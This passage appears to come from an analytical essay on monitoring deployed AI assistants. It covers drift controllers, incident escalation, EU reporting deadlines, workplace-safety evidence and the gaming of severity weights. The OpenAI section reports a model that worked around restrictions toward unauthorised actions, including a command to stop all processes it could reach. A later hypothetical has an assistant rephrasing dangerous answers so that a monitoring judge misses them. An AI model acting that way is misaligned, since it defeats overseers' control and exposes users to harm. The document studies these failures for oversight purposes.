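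Where the operator sets the band matters as much as the alerts, because a slow decline that stays inside it leads to no action.

### Drift2Act

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe a system called Drift2Act that chooses between mild and drastic responses automatically. It uses drift signals to estimate the probabilities of four conditions: no drift, input drift, concept drift and drift in a subgroup. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent outputs and calculates an upper bound on the current failure rate. The bound is

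U = F + √( ln(π²n² / 6δₜ) / 2n ), with δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²).

F is the share of failures among the n labelled outputs, t is the current step number, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lamaakal and colleagues set δ, the permitted chance that the bound is ever too low, at 5%. The n² and t² terms divide this 5% among all possible sample sizes and steps, so the system can check the bound any number of times.

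A gate compares U with τ, the highest acceptable failure rate. If U is at most τ, the system may continue and choose among corrections that require few resources. If U is above τ, it must immediately stop giving unverified predictions and prepare a stronger response.

| Action | Cost | When Drift2Act can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | U at most τ |
| Request labels | 0.05 per label | U at most τ |
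| Recalibrate the model's confidence | 0.2 | U at most τ |
| Adapt the model to recent inputs without labels | 1 | U at most τ |
| Hand outputs to people or another fallback | 0.3 | U above τ, immediately |
| Return to an earlier version | 1.5 | U above τ, at most once in 400 steps |
| Retrain the model | 12 | U above τ, at most once in 800 steps |

The gate's own label audits continue in both conditions. They use up to 64 labels when U is above τ, 32 when U is close to τ or a drift signal is strong, and 8 otherwise.

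Drift2Act picks the low-cost action with the largest expected improvement after subtracting its cost. The expected improvements come from simulated drift. After input drift, adapting the model reduced the failure rate by 7 percentage points and requesting labels reduced it by 2.5. After concept drift, the reductions were 3 points for adapting the model and 7.5 for requesting labels.

Cooldowns are waiting periods between drastic actions. They allow time to see whether a new version works, and they prevent a run of bad readings from causing repeated retraining. When U is too high, Drift2Act returns to an earlier version if the cooldown permits and otherwise tries to retrain. The fallback protects users while both cooldowns are running.

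### How well Drift2Act worked

Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on three streams of images, with τ = 20% and labels arriving 50 steps after each request. The results below are for tissue slides from a series of hospitals. An intervention is needless if the failure rate is already acceptable when it happens.

| Method | Total cost | Steps above the limit | Steps to recover | Steps with a needless intervention |
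|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 5% |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 82% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 21% |
| Abstain when confidence is low | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 14% |
| Drift2Act without the gate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 16% |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 10% |

On a stream of images in five styles, from sketches to photographs, the full system was above the limit for one step, compared with 11 without the gate. The counts were zero and eight on artificially altered photographs, and zero and six in a fourth test, on Amazon reviews. The gate also seemed to reduce needless interventions, from 16% to 10% of steps on the tissue slides.

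Fewer or later labels slowed recovery. With a budget of 1,000 labels instead of 3,000, recovery on the tissue slides took 86 steps instead of 62, and the system spent two steps above the limit. When labels arrived after 100 steps, recovery took 78 steps.

These results conflict with the paper's own definitions. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of the drift until the failure rate is back within the limit. A recovery time of 62 steps should therefore mean at least 62 steps above the limit, but the results show none. The costs are also inconsistent. Adapting costs 1 per step, so the method that adapts at every step and takes 74 steps to recover should have a total cost of at least 74, but the reported total is 58.

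The published settings would also keep the gate closed. Even if none of the 64 labels in the largest audit is a failure, the formula gives an upper bound of 31% at the first step and 45% at step 1,000, both above the 20% limit. To get below the limit, the system would need about 180 labels with no failures at the first step and 370 at step 1,000. Lamaakal and colleagues may have used a different formula or larger samples in the experiments, but their results are weak evidence that the gate works as described until someone reproduces them.

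The idea of the gate is still useful. Drift2Act intervenes unless there is evidence of safety, while the betting test does so only when there is evidence of harm. Intervening by default makes sense when H is much larger than C and a clean sample can realistically establish safety. A hospital might reasonably require evidence of safety before a model reads slides from a new scanner.

This approach suits the assistant less well. If reviewers find 25 unhelpful answers in the first 500 conversations, the formula gives an upper bound of 18%, so the operator could confirm only a very loose limit. For severe failures, confirming a limit of 10 a day would take over two billion clean labels with this formula, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three for a single sample, because the formula's margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, even when failures are extremely rare.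 With either method, the assistant would spend months in fallback mode, and no operator could hand 100,000 conversations a day to people for that long.

### What the bound assumes about sampling

The guarantee requires Drift2Act to choose the outputs it labels uniformly at random from the last 1,024, or at random within groups defined in advance. As in the betting test, drift signals may influence how many outputs it labels but not which ones. If operators also want targeted checks, Lamaakal and colleagues suggest reserving some labels for random audits, which in effect sets a minimum amount of random checking.

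The bound is also slightly out of date, because labels take 50 steps to arrive and the system calculates it for a window that ended 50 steps ago. It also covers the average failure rate over that window, which can hide a sudden change. If the failure rate jumped from 5% to 50%, the window average would take about 340 outputs to pass 20%, plus the 50-step delay. On the tissue slides, Drift2Act raised its first alarm after about 20 steps, which must have come from drift signals rather than new labels.

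### Rules for escalating incidents

Some rules for responding to AI incidents similarly grade the response by severity. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination.

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. The incident falls within the rules' scope, which may exclude areas such as military use.
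3. It belongs to a short list of emergencies: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of control by the developer.
4. It shares a root cause with other recent incidents, in which case officials assess them together.
5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale.
6. Containing it requires cooperation between countries.
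7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries.

The third criterion is a hard trigger, so officials escalate these incidents even if nobody has been harmed yet, much as countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues justify this by arguing that there is little time to intervene, that severe and irreversible harm is highly likely, and that no single organisation sees both the warning and its consequences. The first two are reasons to expect a large pH, and the third is a reason not to wait for proof.

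When Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert that shares information or offers support, and three to no international response. In one of the escalated incidents, users prompted Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate only level 2 or 3, but the fourth criterion allowed the researchers to assess the images together and treat the overall harm as severe.

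That result required some judgment because, by the scale's numerical descriptions, the image incident reached only level 3. It did so in several categories of harm at once, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. The researchers also designed the criteria, chose the incidents and made the assessments. Their test can help find where the rules are hard to apply, but it can't show how often the rules lead to the right answer.

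Gomez and colleagues also found harms that don't occur as separate incidents. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A hard trigger that responded to every such case would always be active, like a rule that paused the assistant after every dangerous answer. The researchers recommend tolerance bands for these harms, with escalation when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. This requires shared definitions and continuous measurement, but AI companies publish occasional studies that use different categories.

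### Reporting deadlines in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first and add details later.

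The shortest deadline applies to problems that may spread or disrupt essential services, not to deaths, so the deadlines reflect urgency as well as severity. They apply only to reporting, so a provider could meet them and still leave a harmful system running for days. Because each deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, poor monitoring delays the report without breaching the deadline.

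The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it moved providers' compliance deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products under EU safety legislation to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

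Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its starting date of 2 August 2026 appears not to have moved. But the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed, so in practice the reporting duty will probably begin to matter on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on plans for monitoring systems already in use.

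Gomez and colleagues criticise the Act for requiring actual harm before most incidents count as serious, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. A provider might see its system give someone detailed help with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The help alone would be enough reason to escalate under their third criterion.

### A pause and a restart at OpenAI

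OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a self-imposed pause. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Some of its steps looked acceptable even though the whole sequence led to something its users had not authorised. OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had not revealed this behaviour.

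OpenAI paused internal access. Before restoring it, the company turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work may continue.

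A pause made sense because only a limited group of employees had access to the model, and stopping it did little harm compared with discovering the problem after a wider release. The new monitor makes a needless intervention even less disruptive, because it interrupts one session and the user can resume it. When an intervention does so little harm, it can be worthwhile even if the evidence is weak.

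OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one of these, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The low grade may reflect the harmless outcome more than what could have happened, which is why Gomez and colleagues have a separate criterion for near misses. The recreated situations also didn't always lead to the same behaviour, so the comparison between the old and new safeguards is imperfect.

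OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It did not publish the number of sessions, interruptions or false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate how reassuring that result is. The account covers internal use of this model and does not mention the Hugging Face breach earlier that month.

OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The change seems sensible if users must judge each interruption themselves, since someone who has resumed 50 harmless sessions may resume the next one without reading it. OpenAI could check for this by planting a few sessions that users ought to stop and counting how many they resume.

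## Objections to putting severe failures first

The case for giving severe failures priority rests on six premises.

1. Reviewers can read only a small share of outputs.
2. Some failures do far more harm than others.
3. The operator can judge in advance how severe each kind of failure is.
4. Minor failures reveal little about severe ones, so reviewers lose little by reading fewer of them.
5. Small declines that the operator tolerates stay small.
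6. Whoever sets the severity weights does so honestly and keeps to them.

If all six premises hold, the operator should use most labels on suspected severe failures, act on those first and let other metrics vary within a tolerance band. The first two hold for the assistant in the running example. Reviewers read 500 of 100,000 conversations, and by the earlier estimates one dangerous answer does as much harm on average as 1,000 unhelpful ones. The other four are much easier to dispute.

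### New, small and unequal harms

A severity-weighted score leaves out kinds of failure that nobody anticipated, as with sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because nobody has given them a weight. Suppose a new version of an assistant starts encouraging lonely users to rely on it instead of their friends. Reviewers who can choose only between "unhelpful", "wrong" and "dangerous" may pass these conversations, because they contain no false statements and the users seem happy.

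If a minimum number of reviews each day are of randomly chosen conversations, reviewers will at least read some with this problem. If 1% of conversations have it, 100 random reviews a day will include one on average, and a week without any is very unlikely. Recognising the problem is harder. If reviewers report only one in ten of the cases they read, there is about a 50% chance that a week passes without a report.

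The operator can give reviewers an "other" category and have someone assess each report filed there within a day. Until it is assessed, it is better to keep the report out of the weighted score, because a guessed weight of 1,000 would turn one finding among 100 random reviews into about a million points.

Even when the operator knows every kind of failure, many small harms can outweigh one large harm. Suppose an update reduces dangerous answers from five to four a day but doubles unhelpful ones from 5,000 to 10,000. If each dangerous answer does $100 of harm and each unhelpful one does $0.10, an operator who gives severe failures strict priority would release the update even though it prevents $100 of harm a day and causes $500.

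A weighted score avoids this mistake, since it would rise from 15,000 to 19,000. But the verdict depends on how much an unhelpful answer costs users. If it costs them less than two cents, the update does more good than harm. Someone who believes that no amount of wasted time can outweigh a death would reject the calculation altogether.

This objection applies more strongly to ignoring common failures than to searching mainly for severe ones. Even if the operator uses most labels for that search, the random floor provides a rough estimate of the unhelpful-answer rate, so the operator can give common failures their full weight when deciding whether to release an update.

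Small harms can also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 2% of conversations are in a minority language, and an update raises the unhelpful-answer rate in that language from 5% to 55%. This adds 1,000 unhelpful answers a day and raises the overall rate from 5% to 6%. The weighted score rises by 1,000, the same as for one more dangerous answer. If the extra failures were spread evenly, someone who has one conversation a day would get one more unhelpful answer every 100 days. A person who uses the affected language that often gets one more every other day, and may have to stop using the assistant.

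Counting unhelpful answers separately for the language would reveal the problem quickly. A uniform sample of 500 includes about ten conversations in the language. Three or more of these would have unhelpful answers on about 1% of normal days, but on 97% of days after the update. If the operator uses 400 of the labels for flagged conversations, the remaining 100 include only about two in this language, so detection takes about a week. An operator who applies this rule to 50 such groups every day would also get a false alarm about every other day. A sensible compromise is to check groups weekly and set a limit on the failure rate in each one, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a high failure rate in one group.

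### Heinrich's triangle

If minor and severe failures have the same causes, reviewers should perhaps read more of the minor ones. Uniform review finds 1,000 unhelpful answers for each dangerous one, so it would provide far more evidence about those causes.

Herbert Heinrich estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which appeared in four editions between 1931 and 1959, that among 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety specialists often draw these numbers as a triangle. Heinrich concluded that minor injuries offer the most valuable clues to the causes of accidents. Many of his readers inferred that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious injuries in the same proportion.

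The evidence for the ratio is poor. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that he could not find the original research. One of the two men who wrote a fifth edition told him they had relied entirely on the earlier editions. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were "similar", and in the third they also involved the same person.

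The fourth edition says that Heinrich's ratio came from a study of over 5,000 cases. By that ratio, more than 4,500 of them would have been accidents without injury, for which companies rarely kept records. Manuele also points out that the ratio can't apply to every kind of accident, since a worker who falls from the tenth floor is less likely to escape unhurt than the ten in eleven chance it implies.

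The definition of a major injury causes further confusion. Heinrich included any injury reported to an insurer, which in practice meant almost anything that needed more than first aid. Manuele heard a safety director say that one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work proved the ratio, but all 31 count as major under Heinrich's definition.

Insurance data show that minor and serious injuries do not always fall in proportion. Between 1999 and 2003, American workers' compensation claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell by about a third as much as claims below $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell by about a fifth as much. Because the expensive claims still fell, minor and serious injuries may share some causes.

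### What later safety research supports

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) tested whether lesser incidents at a mine predict a death there the following year. They used records from 27,446 American mines for 2000 to 2012, including 668 cases where a mine had at least one death in a year. The table shows their odds ratios, the factors by which each additional incident multiplies the odds of a fatal accident the next year. The last column adjusts for hours worked and for the other kinds of incident.

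| Incident | Number | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent link between lesser incidents and deaths reflects mine size, because larger mines have more incidents of every kind. After adjustment for size, ordinary injuries predict almost nothing about deaths. Near misses still predict deaths, but only weakly, since it takes about 35 more near misses to double the odds of a death.

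But these near misses were serious events. Mines had to report certain dangerous incidents even when nobody was hurt, and about three-quarters of these were unplanned rock falls from the roof or face of the mine. Yorio and Moore note that many could easily have killed someone. They speculate that near misses and disabling injuries share more causes with deaths than ordinary injuries do. This would explain why a rock fall that hurt nobody was a better warning than an ordinary injury.

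The result also depends on how researchers measure severity. When Yorio and Moore used lost or restricted workdays instead, mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a later death compared with mines of similar size that had none. The odds ratio was 1.75 for mines with 17 to 100 days, and there was no clear difference for mines with fewer. This looks more like Heinrich's triangle, but Yorio and Moore chose the groups after trying several divisions of the same data, which tends to exaggerate such patterns.

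Yorio and Moore conclude that fewer lesser incidents should lead to fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion. Their data are better evidence that lesser incidents predict deaths than that preventing those incidents would prevent deaths. A badly managed mine may have more incidents of every kind, and preventing sprained ankles there would not stop the roof from collapsing. A later study of American mines, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also found that lesser incidents can predict deaths the next year, with important caveats. It used the same agency's databases, so it is not independent confirmation.

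Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, found no discernible association between the rate of recordable injuries and deaths in data covering 17 years and over a trillion hours of work. The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the recordable-injury rate combines very different kinds of injury. It resembles a plain count of the assistant's failures, in which unhelpful answers obscure dangerous ones.

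The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, shows how badly tracking the wrong kind of minor failure can mislead. Izundu quotes an independent panel's conclusion that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of major accidents. But there were other warning signs at the refinery, where alarms and gauges that could have alerted operators to the overfilled equipment were in disrepair, according to a US Department of Energy (2007) summary of the panel's findings. Inspecting the equipment would have revealed those defects, which counting worker injuries would not have done.

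For the assistant, a useful near miss would be a failure that could have been severe in slightly different circumstances, such as a wrong dose that happens to be harmless for that drug. A vague answer about a recipe would not count. Suppose the assistant's 500 moderate failures a day include 50 near misses about medicines. Uniform review would find one of these about every four days, compared with one dangerous answer every 40 days. If a common cause made both near misses and dangerous answers ten times as frequent, reviewers would find 2.5 near misses a day and could notice the change within a few days.

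Most minor failures do seem to reveal little, but near misses seem to be an exception. The evidence for this comes from mines and other workplaces, so the operator should test whether it applies to AI systems. Reviewers who read 400 flagged conversations a day find about 48 dangerous answers a month, which is enough to check roughly whether topics with many near misses later produce more dangerous answers. The check should use near misses found in random reviews, because reviewers who search where failures have already occurred tend to find more failures there.

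### Declines against a moving reference

A badly designed tolerance band can repeatedly permit a small decline that would be easy to tolerate once. Suppose the assistant starts with a 95% success rate, leaving aside the rarer failures, and the operator allows that rate to fall each month by half a percentage point from the previous month's level.

| Month | Success rate | Unhelpful answers per day | Change from previous month | Change from start |
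|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5,000 | | |
| 1 | 94.5% | 5,500 | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 2 | 94% | 6,000 | −0.5 points | −1 point |
| 6 | 92% | 8,000 | −0.5 points | −3 points |
| 12 | 89% | 11,000 | −0.5 points | −6 points |

Unhelpful answers more than double without triggering an alarm in any month. Over the year, users receive about 1.2 million more of them than they would have at the original rate. Under the earlier weights, these extra answers do as much harm as nearly 1,200 dangerous ones.

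Chance alone would be unlikely to produce 12 declines in a row. But if managers may release any change that causes a decline of at most half a point, they have a reason to use that allowance every month. They might switch to a slightly cheaper model, for example, and each decision can be reasonable on its own.

People's expectations can shift in the same way. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that people can become complacent when time passes without an accident, and accept deviations from safe procedures. They may then compare their work with what they did before instead of with the original standard.

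A fixed reference prevents the repeated decline. If the operator always compares the assistant with the original 95%, the fall to 94% in the second month exceeds the allowance. Confirming this with labels takes longer. With 100 random reviews a day, the fourth monthly comparison has about an 80% chance of showing a decline of more than half a point. With 500 a day, the third comparison would almost certainly show it.

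A fixed reference can become unfair when users' questions change. If the questions get harder, the success rate may fall even though the assistant is as good as before. To check for this, the operator can keep the original version and run it on a random sample of current questions. If the original version also succeeds less often than it used to, the questions have become harder. If it does better than the current version, the assistant has become worse.

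The operator may still need to change the reference, for example when the old version can no longer run. They should do so deliberately and record the reason and the total decline so far. Cao's monitor has a similar safeguard, because its limit on the error rate stays fixed even when it updates its reference inputs.

### A small fault that grew at Anthropic

A small decline can also suddenly become large. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September that year. The first began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long texts. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

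The average share understates how many people noticed the fault. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some fared much worse than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The share of misrouted messages never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service.

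Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation and did not open an investigation until late August. By then two more faults had appeared. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) as the model wrote.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the problem. Its evaluations were noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

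Even good random review could have missed the fault at first. Anthropic did not report how much worse the misdirected answers were, so suppose the same fault in the assistant made 25% of affected answers unhelpful instead of 5%. With 0.8% of conversations affected, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 5.16%. The operator would need over 100,000 random labels, or more than 200 days of the review budget, for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. With 16% affected, the rate would reach 8.2%, and an alarm set at 34 unhelpful answers in 500 would have about a 90% chance of sounding on the first day.

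Yet software could have detected the fault on August 5 without labels, by checking whether short requests were reaching the servers meant for them. Such checks cost little and take no reviewers' time away from severe failures. They work only for faults that engineers can anticipate, but routing errors are easy to anticipate once a company runs several kinds of server.

The fault that discarded tokens had earlier produced a minor symptom, which pointed to a serious problem that nobody fully understood. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and it installed a workaround. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, which could then affect users.

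Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the other two changes. It also replaced the fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens with an exact one that is slightly less efficient. It added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

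The case undermines the assumption that a decline will stay small when nobody knows its cause, though it doesn't test a tolerance band directly, because the company never knowingly tolerated the 0.8%. An operator can reasonably leave the assistant running when a metric worsens slightly, but someone should still look for the reason. Reading 20 of the new failures takes two hours and may be enough to tell a lasting quirk of style from a fault that the next update could multiply.

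### Who sets the weights

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve it for its own sake. A weighted score is open to this because its owner can improve it without improving the system. If the assistant's operator regrades two of the five daily dangerous answers as moderate, which may look defensible in each case, the score improves by 13%, from 15,000 to 13,020.

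Developers often choose the weights by which others judge them, and they have reasons to choose weights that favour themselves. Rao and colleagues list the conflict between competitive pressure and necessary oversight as one barrier to monitoring. Public attention does not reliably correct this. One participant in their workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures over the slow or unequal harms described above.

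The weights can lose their effect even when staff are honest, because people prefer work whose results they can show. Halving unhelpful answers and halving dangerous ones would each lower the assistant's score by 2,500. Under uniform review, the drop in unhelpful answers would be visible within days. Halving dangerous answers would reduce the expected number found in 90 days from about two to about one, a change that nobody could distinguish from chance. A team that has to report progress every quarter will therefore tend to work on unhelpful answers, whatever the weights are.

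Reviewing flagged conversations makes progress on dangerous answers easier to show, but it also makes the automated judge's flags a target for training. Suppose developers train the assistant to get fewer flags. It still gives five dangerous answers a day, but it has learned to phrase some of them differently, so the judge flags one instead of four. Reviewers who read 40% of flagged conversations now find 0.4 dangerous answers a day instead of 1.6. Dangerous answers seem to have fallen by three-quarters, although users receive as many as before. With 100 random reviews a day, reviewers would find one of the dangerous answers that the judge now misses about once every 248 days.

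The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the monitoring judge out of training and by planting dangerous answers in new phrasings to check that the judge still catches them. Abandoning weights would not help, because an operator who only counts failures has in effect given every kind a weight of 1, and can still regrade failures as acceptable or stop looking for them.

### Fixed weights, outside review and unweighted counts

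Fixing the weights before the results are known prevents the operator from choosing whichever numbers favour a new version. In the earlier example, lowering the severe weight from 1,000 to 900 turned an unchanged score into an improvement. The operator will sometimes have good reasons to revise a weight, for instance after learning that users follow bad advice more often than expected. It can then publish the score under both the old and the new weights for a few months, along with the reason for the change. Otherwise, readers would be in the same position as Heinrich's, who had neither an explanation for the changes to his ratio nor the original data.

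Fixed weights do not prevent misgrading, so outsiders also need to check the grades. A small random check would probably miss the regrading described above. A random sample of 100 of the 502 failures graded as moderate would miss both dangerous answers about two times in three. Outside reviewers should concentrate on conversations that the automated judge flagged as dangerous but the operator's own reviewers graded as moderate, and should grade them without seeing the earlier verdict.

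BP's experience suggests how much the reviewers' task matters. According to the Department of Energy, BP's internal auditors concentrated on compliance and legal questions instead of safety performance, and the company did not make sure that every deficiency was fixed. The independent panel had a broader task, and it let BP correct factual errors but took sole responsibility for its conclusions. BP formed the panel only after the explosion, at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, so an operator who wants to prevent disasters has to arrange such a review much earlier. Reviewers of an AI system also need access to conversations, which may be difficult to get when privacy rules restrict even the AI company's own engineers.

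Publishing unweighted counts lets people who disagree with the weights apply their own. For the update that left the assistant's score at 15,000, the counts would show that dangerous answers had doubled. This seems the most useful remedy, because it makes the choice of weights matter less and adds little work for the operator once reviewers have done the grading.

Raw counts can make an operator look worse for checking more. When the assistant's operator starts reviewing flagged conversations, the number of dangerous answers found rises from 0.025 to 1.6 a day, although the assistant has not changed. If the operator publishes only these counts, a competitor that hardly looks for dangerous answers will seem safer. The operator should therefore publish estimated totals with margins of error, and state how many conversations reviewers read and how they selected them.

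The operator should also break totals down by topic and group of users. BP's reporting system combined data from its refineries as it moved up the company, so executives could miss problems at a single site. An operator that looked only at totals would likewise miss the language group whose answers became mostly unhelpful while the overall rate rose by one point. Detailed figures for very small groups might identify individual users, so the operator may have to show those figures to outside reviewers and publish only broader categories.
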